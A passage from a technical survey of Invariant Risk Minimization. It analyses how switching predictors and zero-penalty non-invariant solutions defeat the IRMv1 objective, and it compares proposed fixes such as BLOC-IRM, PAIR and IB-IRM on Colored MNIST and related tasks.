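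With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the bound is about 0.04 for $d_s = 100$ and about $3 \cdot 10^{-14}$ for $d_s = 1000$. It is loose, and the true probability for $d_s = 100$ is closer to 0.001. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, a training set of a million examples would almost certainly contain none outside the balls. The switching predictor and the invariant one would then give the same output on every example, so no objective computed from those outputs could separate them. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that telling them apart would take exponentially many samples.

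With unlimited data the difference is detectable but tiny. The penalty in the theorem is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the classifier's coefficients. Inside the balls, the spurious outputs are zero, so changing their coefficients has no effect and the gradient for them is zero. Outside, an example contributes at most the size of $z_s$, because the error in a predicted probability can't exceed 1. Such examples have probability at most $p$, and squaring the gradient gives a penalty of order

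$$p^2\left(c_\varepsilon\, d_s + \overline{\|\mu\|^2}\right),$$

where $c_\varepsilon$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\overline{\|\mu\|^2}$ is the average squared length of the training means. The proof treats the gradient for the invariant coefficients as exactly zero. That isn't quite right, since the ERM predictions outside the balls affect it too, but the missing contribution is also of order $p^2$.

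The proof's bound on the penalty is useful only in high dimensions. For $d_s = 1000$ and means of squared length 1,000, the bound is about $10^{-23}$. For $d_s = 100$ and means of squared length 100, it is about 2.5, which is too large to be useful, although the true penalty is below 0.001.

The switching predictor incurs only a small penalty, and it will often have a lower loss than the invariant predictor because it uses the ERM rule outside the balls. When it does, the gain is proportional to the probability of landing outside the balls, while the penalty is proportional to the square of that probability. For any fixed $\lambda$, the gain therefore outweighs the penalty once $d_s$ is large enough. Only an infinite $\lambda$, applied to unlimited data, would exclude the switching predictor. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a non-invariant predictor could do well on both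 terms of their objective. It can, to within a negligible amount, when the objective is penalized and the representation is nonlinear.

### Reversed correlations in a new environment

The theorem also describes what the switching predictor does at test time. Suppose that the mean of a new environment lies at least $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$, for some $\delta > 0$. Then the predictor matches ERM on at least a fraction $1 - q$ of the new examples, where

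$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

and $E$ is again the number of training environments. The proof encloses each ball in a half-space and bounds the probability that a new example falls into it. This only involves the spread of the new examples in one direction. The appendix uses a variance of $d_s$ for that direction, but the correct value is 1. With the right variance, the fraction of new examples inside the balls is at most $2E \cdot F(-\delta\sqrt{d_s})$, with $F$ as in the previous section. This is smaller than $q$ whenever there are at least two spurious dimensions. The theorem therefore survives the slip, and the failure begins closer to the training data than its statement suggests.

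A numerical example shows that having many environments helps little. Suppose there are 1,000 spurious dimensions and 2,000 training environments, about twice as many as the linear theorem requires. The training means scatter around the vector $m = (1, \dots, 1)$, with variance 1 in each coordinate. There is one invariant feature, with mean 1 and variance 1. Consider a new environment with mean $-m$, so that the average relation between the spurious features and the label is reversed. The squared distance from a new example to the center of any one ball is typically 2,000 or more, while the squared radius of each ball is only 1,500. Practically every new example therefore lands outside all the balls, where the predictor applies the ERM rule, which is wrong in this environment.

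| Predictor | Accuracy in training | New mean $-\mu_1$ | New mean $-m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal invariant | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| ERM | about 100% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Switching, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ | 84% | 84% | about 0% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of the failure in the last column. The error rate in a new environment exceeds $0.975 - q$ if the environment is as far away as before and three more conditions hold:

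- In every training environment, the ERM coefficients are reasonably predictive. Formally, some $\gamma < 1$ satisfies $\beta_{\text{ERM}} \cdot \mu_e \ge 2(1-\gamma)\|\mu_e\|^2$ for all $e$.
- The new mean is a reversed combination of the training means, $-\sum_e \alpha_e \mu_e$.
- The reversal is strong enough to outweigh the invariant features:

$$\sum_e \alpha_e \|\mu_e\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2 + |\beta_0|/2 + \sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1-\gamma},$$

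where $\beta_0 = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ measures how unbalanced the labels are and $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ERM predictor's score given the label. Together the conditions put the average score of an example at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and $F(2)$ is about 0.977.

The proof also requires every $\alpha_e$ to be nonnegative, a condition missing from the theorem. The proof multiplies the first condition by $-\alpha_e$, and a negative $\alpha_e$ would reverse the resulting inequality.

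The distance condition excludes the exact mirror image of a training environment, because there is a ball around $-\mu_e$ as well as around $\mu_e$. In a mirrored environment, the switching predictor still uses only the invariant features, so it keeps its 84% accuracy while ERM falls to about 0% (middle column of results). The paper's informal summary, that the predictor has almost no accuracy when the correlations are reversed, is therefore too broad.

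### Whether training would find the switch

This proves that a bad predictor with a near-perfect objective value exists. It doesn't prove that gradient descent would find it, and it would be surprising if a network learned the positions of 4,000 balls. When no training example lies outside the balls, the objective doesn't determine what the predictor does there, so its behavior there depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer.

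Little published theory addresses this point. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that earlier work doesn't characterize which of the possible IRMv1 solutions a learning algorithm selects, and studies the question for regularized linear models.

*Malign Overfitting* gives no such characterization for nonlinear networks. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) discusses a linear classifier with one invariant and one spurious feature, where gradient descent eventually favors the invariant feature, but very slowly. In one setting, when the paper's own method had reduced the ratio of spurious to invariant weight to 0.001, the ratio under ERM was still at least 0.09. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a proof that an infinitely wide two-layer network extrapolates linear functions correctly if its training data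 is diverse enough. These results suggest that training can favor simple rules, but neither covers a deep network trained with an invariance penalty.

The IRM objective was supposed to single out the invariant predictor. If finding that predictor also depends on the optimizer's implicit bias, then justifying IRM requires showing that this bias favors the invariant predictor.

Requiring the predictor to be smooth would rule out the abrupt, artificial-looking switch but wouldn't remove the problem. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the spurious features could fade in gradually over a couple of standard deviations beyond the balls. Even at a hundredth of their full weight, they would overwhelm the invariant feature.

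Requiring the predictor to be simple is a more promising defense, since the invariant rule doesn't need to store any balls. Restricting the predictor to polynomials would exclude the switch, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a ball is zero everywhere. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues proved a positive result of this kind. They assumed that the label is a polynomial of the invariant features plus noise, and that the input is a linear mixture of the hidden features. With enough data and sufficiently diverse environments, IRM then comes close to the ideal predictor. However, the number of environments needed grows as $n^k$, where $n$ is the input dimension and $k$ is the degree of the polynomial. For 100 inputs and degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 environments. They left nonlinear mixing, which images would require, to future work.

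Two other proposals penalize a different kind of complexity. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues choose the invariant predictor with the lowest output entropy among those that predict well. In practice, they add the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) similarly selects the features that share the least information with the input. Both quantities depend on the model's outputs over the training distribution, and the switch changes those outputs on at most a fraction $p$ of that distribution, so it would barely change either penalty.

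Compression could help more in the two-hospital example, because position and the mark together take two bits, while the shadow takes only one. But the altered position feature also takes one bit, and it predicts better than the shadow, matching the diagnosis 85% of the time at both hospitals.

The remaining solution is to collect enough environments to cover the space of possible ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that this would work, but argue that ERM or minimizing the worst loss among the training environments would then do just as well. Coverage is also infeasible in high dimensions. If new environments come from the same distribution as the 2,000 in the example, it would take more than $10^{41}$ training environments for the balls to contain even half of the new examples.

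Their claim about ERM holds if the training environments include the reversed correlations, but covering the possible inputs is not enough to guarantee it. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues proved that covering the feature values is enough for both ERM and IRM to generalize in a linear classification model where the spurious features add no information about the label beyond what the invariant ones provide. In Colored MNIST, color adds information because some labels are noisy. Both colors appear with every digit in training, yet IRMv1 was far more accurate than ERM in the test environment. IRM can therefore improve on ERM when new inputs resemble the training inputs and only the correlations change. The objective barely constrains the predictor on inputs far from the training data.

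## Non-invariant predictors that satisfy the gradient penalty exactly

The switching predictor violates the IRM constraint slightly, where there is almost no data. Kamath and colleagues found other predictors that use a spurious feature and still have an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero, even with unlimited data and every possible input occurring in every environment. These predictors exist because the penalty measures only how each environment's loss changes when the classifier is rescaled. Adding more environments doesn't exclude them.

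### The two-bit problem

The example reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The bit $X_2$ stands for its color and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. The two errors are independent. In the 2019 experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.25, and $\beta_e$ was 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

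The exact IRM constraint excludes every non-invariant predictor in this example. A representation sorts the four possible inputs into groups, and the constraint requires the average label within each group to be the same in every environment. Kamath and colleagues checked all 15 possible groups and found only five whose average label doesn't depend on $\beta_e$. The only representations that use just these groups are a constant, $X_1$ alone, and the product $X_1X_2$. The constant and the product carry no information about the label, so the best prediction from them is zero. $X_1$ gives the invariant predictor, which under squared loss outputs $(1-2\alpha)X_1$. Two environments with different values of $\beta_e$ are enough to exclude all other representations.

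The scalar version of IRM, which is IRMv1 with infinite $\lambda$, requires only a zero gradient in each training environment. For squared loss, a predictor $\varphi$ meets this requirement in an environment when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(X)\,(\varphi(X) - Y)\big] = 0.$$

### Solving for zero penalty

Kamath and colleagues concentrated on odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both bits do. Such a predictor is determined by two numbers, $a = \varphi(1,1)$ and $b = \varphi(1,-1)$. Averaging over the four combinations of correct and incorrect bits turns the condition into

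$$(1-\beta_e)\big[(1-\alpha)(a^2-a) + \alpha(b^2+b)\big] + \beta_e\big[\alpha(a^2+a) + (1-\alpha)(b^2-b)\big] = 0.$$

The left side is linear in $\beta_e$. If it is zero at two different values of $\beta_e$, both brackets must be zero, and then the condition holds for every $\beta_e$. Two training environments therefore determine the set of solutions, and adding more environments excludes none of them. The same argument applies to logistic loss and to predictors that aren't odd.

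Adding the two brackets, and subtracting one from the other, gives

$$a^2 + b^2 = (1-2\alpha)(a+b), \qquad (1-2\alpha)(a^2-b^2) = a-b.$$

The equation on the right leaves two possibilities. If $a = b$, the output depends only on $X_1$, and the other equation gives $a = 0$ or $a = 1-2\alpha$, which are the zero predictor and the invariant predictor. Otherwise

$$a + b = \frac{1}{1-2\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1.$$

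At $\alpha = 0.1$, the sum is 1.25 and the two numbers are 0.9557 and 0.2943, in either order. A predictor with these outputs depends on the color and has zero penalty in every environment.

The extra pair doesn't always exist. Since $(a-b)^2 = 2(a^2+b^2) - (a+b)^2$, the equations require

$$(a-b)^2 = 2 - \frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)^2} \ge 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \alpha(1-\alpha) \le \frac18.$$

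For a shape bit that is right more often than wrong, this means $\alpha \le 0.146$, and at the limit itself the pair merges with the invariant predictor. The cutoff agrees with a closed-form solution that Léon Bottou sent to Kamath and colleagues after they had found the numbers numerically. He wrote an odd predictor as $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and obtained

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2(1-2\alpha)}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4(1-2\alpha)^2}}.$$

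At $\alpha = 0.1$ these weights are 0.625 and ±0.331, whose sum and difference are again 0.956 and 0.294.

The original experiment, which made IRMv1 look successful, couldn't have revealed this problem because it used $\alpha = 0.25$, where the pair doesn't exist. At that value, the scalar version finds the invariant predictor, which has a loss of 0.375 in every environment (the loss is half the squared error). ERM has a loss of 0.985 at $\beta_e = 0.9$, almost twice that of always predicting zero.

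The cutoff of 0.146 applies only to odd predictors. A general predictor has four outputs, and zero penalty requires them to satisfy only two equations. The zero-penalty predictors therefore form continuous families, and some of them have lower training loss than the invariant predictor for some $\alpha$ above the cutoff. For example, when $\alpha = 0.2$ and the training environments have $\beta_e$ of 0.1 and 0.2, a predictor that outputs 0.770 for the input $(1,1)$, −0.432 for $(-1,-1)$, and $0.546\,X_1$ when the bits disagree has zero penalty up to rounding. Its average training loss is 0.318, against 0.320 for the invariant predictor, and its loss at $\beta_e = 0.9$ is 0.339. The harm is small, and it disappears at $\alpha = 0.25$, where the invariant predictor has the lowest loss of all zero-penalty predictors for every $\beta_e$, because the odd parts of these predictors fill a convex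 region on which the loss is linear.

### Errors that cancel

The extra predictor at $\alpha = 0.1$ misses the average label, which is the best output under squared loss, on every input. But it does so in two directions:

| Input (with $X_1 = 1$) | Output | Average label at $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Average label at $\beta_e = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Bits disagree | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

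The predictor is too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The penalty adds up these errors, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs and by the size of the output. At $\beta_e = 0.2$ the two contributions are 0.007 and −0.007, and at 0.25 they are 0.018 and −0.018. Rescaling the output would reduce one error and increase the other, so it can't lower the loss. A classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would lower the loss, so the predictor violates the exact constraint.

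Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the form of the condition. If $o$ is the predictor's output, exact IRM with squared loss requires the average label given $o$ to equal $o$. The right side is the same in every environment, so the left side must be too. The scalar version requires only $\mathbb{E}[oY] = \mathbb{E}[o^2]$, whose right side can change between environments. For the extra predictor, it is 0.70 at $\beta_e = 0.2$ and 0.67 at $\beta_e = 0.25$, so the equation holds in both environments even though both sides change. Huh and Baidya propose a reciprocal principle based on the average output given the label. They also construct a linear regression problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments, in which the penalty again allows two non-invariant predictors, one with a lower training loss than the invariant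 predictor.

### A stronger penalty can make the predictor worse

The extra solutions would be harmless if the loss term rejected them. Kamath and colleagues compared the methods with $\alpha = 0.1$, training environments at $\beta_e = 0.2$ and 0.25, and a test environment at 0.9:

| Method | Output when bits agree | Output when bits disagree | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.25 | Test loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
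| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The outputs are for $X_1 = 1$. Exact IRM has a slightly higher training loss than ERM, but its loss does not rise in the test. The scalar version also has a higher training loss than ERM, and it does worse than ERM in the test. It relies more on color, with a weight of 0.33 on $X_2$ compared with 0.25 for ERM.

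As $\lambda$ grows from zero, IRMv1's solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar one, and the weight on color rises along the way. Increasing $\lambda$ is the natural response to a model that still uses color, but in this problem it would make the model rely on color more. Kamath and colleagues computed this path by listing the odd stationary points of the objective and comparing them, because typical optimizers sometimes stopped at a local minimum.

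Whether training favors the wrong solution depends on the average of $\beta_e$ over the training environments. The extra predictor's loss is $0.085 + 0.331\,\beta_e$ and the invariant predictor's is always 0.18, so the extra predictor has the lower average loss whenever the average $\beta_e$ is below about 0.29, however many environments there are. Above 0.71, the predictor with the values of $a$ and $b$ exchanged has a lower loss than the invariant predictor. Between these limits the invariant predictor has a lower loss than both, although predictors that aren't odd narrow the range in which it has the lowest loss to roughly 0.33–0.67. Adding the test environment to the training set would raise the average to 0.45, which is within that range, but an invariance method is meant to work without data in which the spurious correlation has reversed.

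ERM, exact IRM and scalar IRM all predict the sign of $X_1$ in this example, so all three are 90% accurate in every environment. More generally, whenever the extra pair exists for $\alpha$ below 0.146, both $a$ and $b$ are positive, so color never overrides shape. The predictor is badly calibrated in new environments, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy, but its classifications don't change. This failure is much less severe than those in the previous two sections, where accuracy could fall almost to zero.

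The same failure occurs with logistic loss, but over a narrower range. At $\alpha = 0.05$, with training environments at $\beta_e = 0.1$ and 0.2, the invariant predictor outputs ±2.94. For $X_1 = 1$, the extra predictor outputs 4.98 when the bits agree and 0.90 when they don't. The extra predictor has the lower loss as long as every $\beta_e$ is below 0.25. Kamath and colleagues saw such failures for any $\alpha$ below 0.077.

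### Colored MNIST with the harmful settings

Unlike the predictor in the two-bit analysis, a network trained on images sees finitely many examples, may not recognize every digit, and may not reach the global minimum of the objective. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained the small fully connected network from the 2019 paper on Colored MNIST with $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same training environments as above. They ran each method 100 times with squared loss, using random settings and random training splits.

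The failure was milder than the theory predicts. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, whereas the exact solutions differ by 0.10. For both methods, the run with the best training objective did about as well as always predicting zero. IRMv1 had lost the clear advantage it had at $\alpha = 0.25$, but it wasn't worse than ERM.

The fully connected network receives shape and color mixed in the same pixels. Kamath and colleagues also tried a network with one branch for the grayscale image and another for the color, which is closer to the two-bit problem. IRMv1's disadvantage was easier to see with this network, and clearest when they swapped the features' roles so that color was invariant and shape was spurious. These two versions are identical in the two-bit analysis, so the difference between them must come from how the network learns shape and color. The failure was generally less visible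 with logistic loss.

These results support the theory but don't confirm the size of the effect it predicts. The extra solutions exist for any network flexible enough to represent them, but training doesn't reliably find them.

### Enlarging the class of classifiers

Replacing the single scale with a vector of weights, so that the penalty tests more directions of change, doesn't fix the problem. Kamath and colleagues proved that, when the representation is unrestricted, linear classifiers on any number of features allow exactly the same predictors as a scalar. A representation can put its whole output into one feature and set the others to zero, so the additional weights don't affect the prediction.

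A nonlinear classifier can impose more conditions. In the two-bit problem, one more would be enough for odd predictors. If the penalty also tested whether adding a small multiple of the output's cube would lower the loss, the two errors would have to cancel under two different weightings, which is possible only if both are zero. With richer inputs, more errors can cancel one another, so a fixed number of conditions doesn't guarantee that they are all zero. Huh and Baidya extend their criticism to classifiers built from mixtures of nonlinear functions for this kind of reason.

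Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, took the gradient with respect to all the classifier's parameters and called the resulting objective IRMv0. Their full method, BLOC-IRM, uses this penalty in a different training procedure. It gives each environment its own classifier on top of a shared representation, updates each classifier by one gradient step, and averages the classifiers into one. It then updates the representation to lower the sum of the averaged classifier's loss and the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to that classifier.

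They tested it on the same Colored MNIST environments as Kamath and colleagues. The gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst test accuracy, which would be zero for an invariant predictor:

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.1% | 13.8 points |
| IRMv1 | 76.9% | 27.7 points |
| BLOC-IRM | 84.2% | 11.0 points |

BLOC-IRM clearly improves on IRMv1, but it beats ERM by only about one point and its predictor still varies with color. Zhang and colleagues concede that the advantage over ERM is "not strong enough" and say that solving this case wasn't their main aim. They also changed the penalty and the training procedure together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped. If the classifier is a single linear layer, the result on linear classifiers still applies and the extra solutions remain.

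Zhang and colleagues also found that batch size and the choice of test environment affect comparisons of this kind. Earlier studies had trained on all 50,000 Colored MNIST images at once. In the original $\alpha = 0.25$ problem, switching to batches of about 1,000 raised IRMv1's average accuracy from 67.1% to 68.3% and IRMv0's from 65.4% to 68.4%, so IRMv1's apparent advantage was an effect of batch size. They also tested each model in 19 environments, with $\beta_e$ from 0.05 to 0.95, instead of only at 0.9. The results show that high accuracy in one reversed environment is weak evidence of invariance. A method that averages separate classifiers for each environment ranked above IRMv1 at 0.9 but below it when $\beta_e$ was under 0.4, and its accuracy varied by 8.8 points across the 19 environments, compared with 3.4 for IRMv1.

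### Adding a second penalty

Another repair keeps the gradient penalty and adds a condition that the extra predictors fail. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that no value of $\lambda$ makes IRMv1 favor the invariant predictor in the harmful two-bit example, because the extra predictor also has zero penalty and has a lower loss in both training environments. In multi-objective optimization terms, the extra predictor *dominates* the invariant one, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

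They therefore added the variance of the environments' losses, the penalty used in risk extrapolation. The extra predictor's losses are 0.15 and 0.17, so this term penalizes it but not the invariant predictor, whose losses are equal. For odd predictors with zero gradient penalty, the loss equals $\tfrac12(1 - \mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)^2])$. How often the bits agree depends on $\beta_e$, so this loss can be the same in all environments only if $a^2 = b^2$. The extra pair has different positive values for $a$ and $b$, so it is ruled out, and only the zero predictor and the invariant one remain. Chen, Zhou and colleagues state a general version of this result for the two-bit problem at every $\alpha$.

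The combined objective has two penalty weights to tune instead of one. Their optimizer, PAIR, adjusts the weights during training according to a stated preference among the objectives. In most experiments they set this preference to $1$ for the training loss, $10^{10}$ for the gradient penalty and $10^{12}$ for the variance. On Colored MNIST they obtained these test accuracies, averaged over 10 runs:

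| Method | Original problem ($\alpha = 0.25$) | Harmful settings ($\alpha = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Variance penalty only | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Both penalties, PAIR | 68.6–69.2% | 83.7% |
| Best possible | 75% | 90% |

Most of the improvement at $\alpha = 0.1$ comes from the variance penalty. Adding the gradient penalty with fixed weights lowered accuracy slightly, and PAIR's 0.8-point lead over the variance penalty alone is smaller than the variation between runs. Chen, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the variance penalty is enough for the two-bit problem. They keep the gradient penalty because the variance becomes a weak signal when the training environments are similar. In a test at $\alpha = 0.25$, with one environment fixed at $\beta_e = 0.1$ and the other moved towards it, accuracy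 fell more sharply with the variance penalty than with IRMv1.

IRMv1 beats ERM in these experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found it six points worse than ERM, and Kamath and colleagues found the two about equal in test loss. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the measures differ. But the training environments were the same, and the ranking of IRMv1 and ERM seems to depend on settings that the theory doesn't cover.

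A regression experiment gives better evidence for combining the penalties. The label was $\sin(X_1) + 1$, and the two training environments were Gaussian clouds of points with different values of an irrelevant input $X_2$. Predictions depended on $X_2$ under the gradient penalty, the variance penalty, and a fixed-weight combination of the two. PAIR's predictions were almost independent of $X_2$ where the environments' values of $X_1$ overlapped. Chen, Zhou and colleagues judged this mainly from plots, after trying several preferences for PAIR. PAIR also had the best average rank of nine methods on six real datasets, at 2.2 compared with 4.5 for ERM and 7.7 for IRMv1. We can't tell from those datasets whether zero-penalty solutions caused IRMv1's poor results.

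The variance penalty fixes the two-bit problem because the invariant predictor has the same loss in every environment of that problem. In the 2019 regression example, label noise differs between environments, so the invariant predictor's loss differs too, and the variance penalty would penalize the predictor it is supposed to recover.

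## When the invariant features already determine the label

In the examples so far, the spurious features carry information about the label that the invariant features lack, so a predictor that uses them has a lower training loss. IRM can also fail when the spurious features add no information. A predictor that uses only the invariant features is then as accurate as possible, but so are many predictors that rely partly on spurious features, and neither the loss nor the constraint selects the invariant one.

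### Full and partial information

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues call the invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the input says nothing more about the label. Formally, if $\Phi^*$ extracts the invariant features, the label and the input are independent given those features:

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}.$$

If this condition fails in some environment, the invariant features are *partially informative*.

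A person labels a clear photograph "cow" by looking at the animal. The grass doesn't affect the label, so the animal's shape is fully informative. In the earlier example of the two hospitals, the shadow on the lung is only partially informative, because the patient's position gives further evidence about the diagnosis.

Random labeling errors don't change this classification by themselves. If someone mislabels 5% of the cow photographs at random, the background doesn't indicate which ones, and shape is still fully informative. In Colored MNIST, however, Arjovsky and colleagues chose each color to match the label after the random flips, so color carries information about the flips that shape lacks.

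### A predictor with no errors to detect

Let the label $Y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the invariant feature $z_c$ equal $Y$. The spurious feature $z_s$ is $Y$ in one training environment and $2Y$ in the other. A predictor that outputs the sign of $z_c + z_s$ makes no errors in training, because the sum is $2Y$ in one environment and $3Y$ in the other. No classifier can do better, so the predictor satisfies the IRM constraint under the 0–1 loss, which counts errors. If $z_s$ is $-3Y$ in a new environment, the sum is $-2Y$ and every prediction is wrong.

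Additional environments may not help. If $z_s = kY$, the sum has the correct sign whenever $k$ is greater than −1, so the predictor remains feasible after adding any number of environments with positive $k$. An environment with $k = -0.5$ reverses the correlation, which rules out using $z_s$ alone but not using the sum.

Logistic loss doesn't solve the problem either. A predictor that outputs $5(z_c + z_s)$ has an IRMv1 penalty of about $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$, and scaling the output up reduces it further. A network that memorizes noisy labels can make the penalty vanish in a similar way.

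Squared loss does rule out using $z_s$ if the predictor is linear. For $az_c + bz_s$ to equal $Y$ in both environments, $a + b$ and $a + 2b$ must both be 1, so $b = 0$. This works because linear regression has to get the size of the output right, while classification needs only the sign. But squared loss no longer rules out $z_s$ if a flexible classifier is applied to the sum $z_c + z_s$. The sum is ±2 in one environment and ±3 in the other, so there are no shared feature values at which the constraint could compare the environments.

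In Colored MNIST, label noise allows the constraint under squared or logistic loss to exclude a representation that keeps both shape and color. Among images whose shape and color point to different labels, the label agrees with the shape in 25% of cases in the training environment where color is 90% reliable, and in 43% where it is 80% reliable. The constraint excludes the representation because these shares differ. Without the random label flips, the label would always agree with the shape in both environments, and the constraint would allow the representation. Under 0–1 loss, the constraint would allow it even with the flips, because both shares are below half and following the color is the best guess in both environments.

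### Guarantees for linear classification

Ahuja and colleagues proved their results for a model in which the sign of $w^* \cdot z_c$ determines the label before noise is added, where $w^*$ is a fixed vector and $z_c$ are the invariant features. Noise then flips the label with a fixed probability $q < 1/2$, independently of all the features. The input is an invertible linear mixture of $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_s$. The features' distributions may change arbitrarily between environments, and the lowest possible robust error is $q$. In training, the invariant features are bounded and the two classes are separated by a gap, with $|w^* \cdot z_c|$ always at least some margin $c > 0$.

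Under these conditions, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a robust error of $q$ if new environments may contain new values of the invariant features. Suppose every cow in training has $z_c = (2, 1)$ and every camel has $z_c = (-2, -1)$. The rules "cow if $z_1 + z_2 > 0$" and "cow if $z_1 - z_2 > 0$" both fit this data, but they give different labels to an animal at $(1, 2)$. A deterministic algorithm returns the same predictor whichever rule is true, so its error at that point is $1 - q$ under one of them. The general proof works by tilting the true boundary slightly, which changes no training label because of the gap. It requires at least two invariant dimensions.

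This impossibility result doesn't contradict the guarantees for linear regression, where the labels give the values of a linear function, not just its sign. It doesn't apply to the Gaussian classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues either, because Gaussian features are unbounded and leave no gap between the classes.

Suppose that the invariant features take only values that also occur in training. ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of invariant and spurious values also occurs in training, but both can fail if the spurious features can take new values. Adding a spurious term that never exceeds $c/2$ on the training data changes none of the training predictions. The error in every training environment stays at $q$, the lowest possible, so the new predictor minimizes the loss and satisfies the constraint. A large enough spurious value in a new environment reverses the new predictor's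 prediction. The proof shows that both objectives allow such predictors, but it does not show that training will find them.

### Why compression can help

As a remedy, Ahuja and colleagues propose the entropy criterion mentioned earlier, a form of *information bottleneck* that favors accurate predictors that retain little information about the input. Their IB-IRM method combines this criterion with the IRM constraint, while IB-ERM uses it without the constraint.

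In an example with two binary features, the invariant feature equals the label and the spurious one matches it 90% of the time. Keeping both features takes 1.47 bits of entropy, while keeping either one alone takes 1 bit. Of the two features, only the invariant one predicts the label without error, so the bottleneck selects it.

The general theorem assumes that the spurious features are a noisy linear function of the invariant ones:

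$$z_s = Az_c + W_e.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same in every training environment, and the noise $W_e$ is bounded, independent of $z_c$ and zero on average. The score of a linear predictor is then

$$u \cdot z_c + v \cdot z_s = (u + A^\top v) \cdot z_c + v \cdot W_e.$$

Dropping the last term lowers the entropy, because adding independent bounded noise to a bounded variable always increases its entropy. Dropping it also causes no new errors. The noise has mean zero, so it sometimes pushes the score towards the wrong side, and a predictor that is correct even then is also correct without the noise. The predictor with the lowest entropy therefore has $v = 0$. If the invariant features take no new values, IB-ERM and IB-IRM both succeed, and the invariance constraint contributes nothing.

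The example with multipliers 1 and 2 doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, since $z_s$ has no noise and $A$ changes between environments. Within each environment, $z_c$, $z_s$ and their sum each have an entropy of one bit, so minimizing entropy doesn't favor any of them. The practical version penalizes variance instead, which is easier to compute and sets an upper limit on entropy. Over the pooled data, this penalty selects $z_c$, because the best output size is the same in both environments and only $z_c$ produces it in both. But if the invariant feature had the multipliers 1 and 2 and the spurious feature were constant in size, the same penalty would select the spurious feature.

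Compression can also remove useful features when they are only partially informative. In another example from the paper, the label is 1 if exactly one of two invariant bits is 1, apart from random flips. A spurious bit copies the final label with an error rate that is lower than the flip rate but varies between environments. Because the two invariant bits also have twice the entropy of the spurious bit, the bottleneck alone would keep the spurious bit. The invariance constraint excludes it because its error rate varies.

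Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two. For linear regression with partially informative features, they prove that the 2019 guarantee for IRM also holds for IB-IRM, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. Only IB-IRM has a guarantee in both cases, so they recommend it when the user doesn't know which case applies.

### Experiments with the bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues compared the four methods on image tasks and obtained these test accuracies:

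| Task | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, clean labels | Full | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Original Colored MNIST | Partial | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Wildlife cameras | Full (assumed) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects on colored backgrounds | Full (assumed) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

In the task with clean labels, each of the ten digits has its own color. All the images in one training environment and 90% in the other have their digit's color, and the test colors are random. As the theory predicts, the bottleneck helped and the IRM penalty made little difference. But a model trained on images without the color correlation reached 99.0% accuracy, so the bottleneck recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

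The results for the original Colored MNIST depend on tuning with data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. The wildlife results come from one test location and three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for ERM, so they are weak evidence for small differences between methods.

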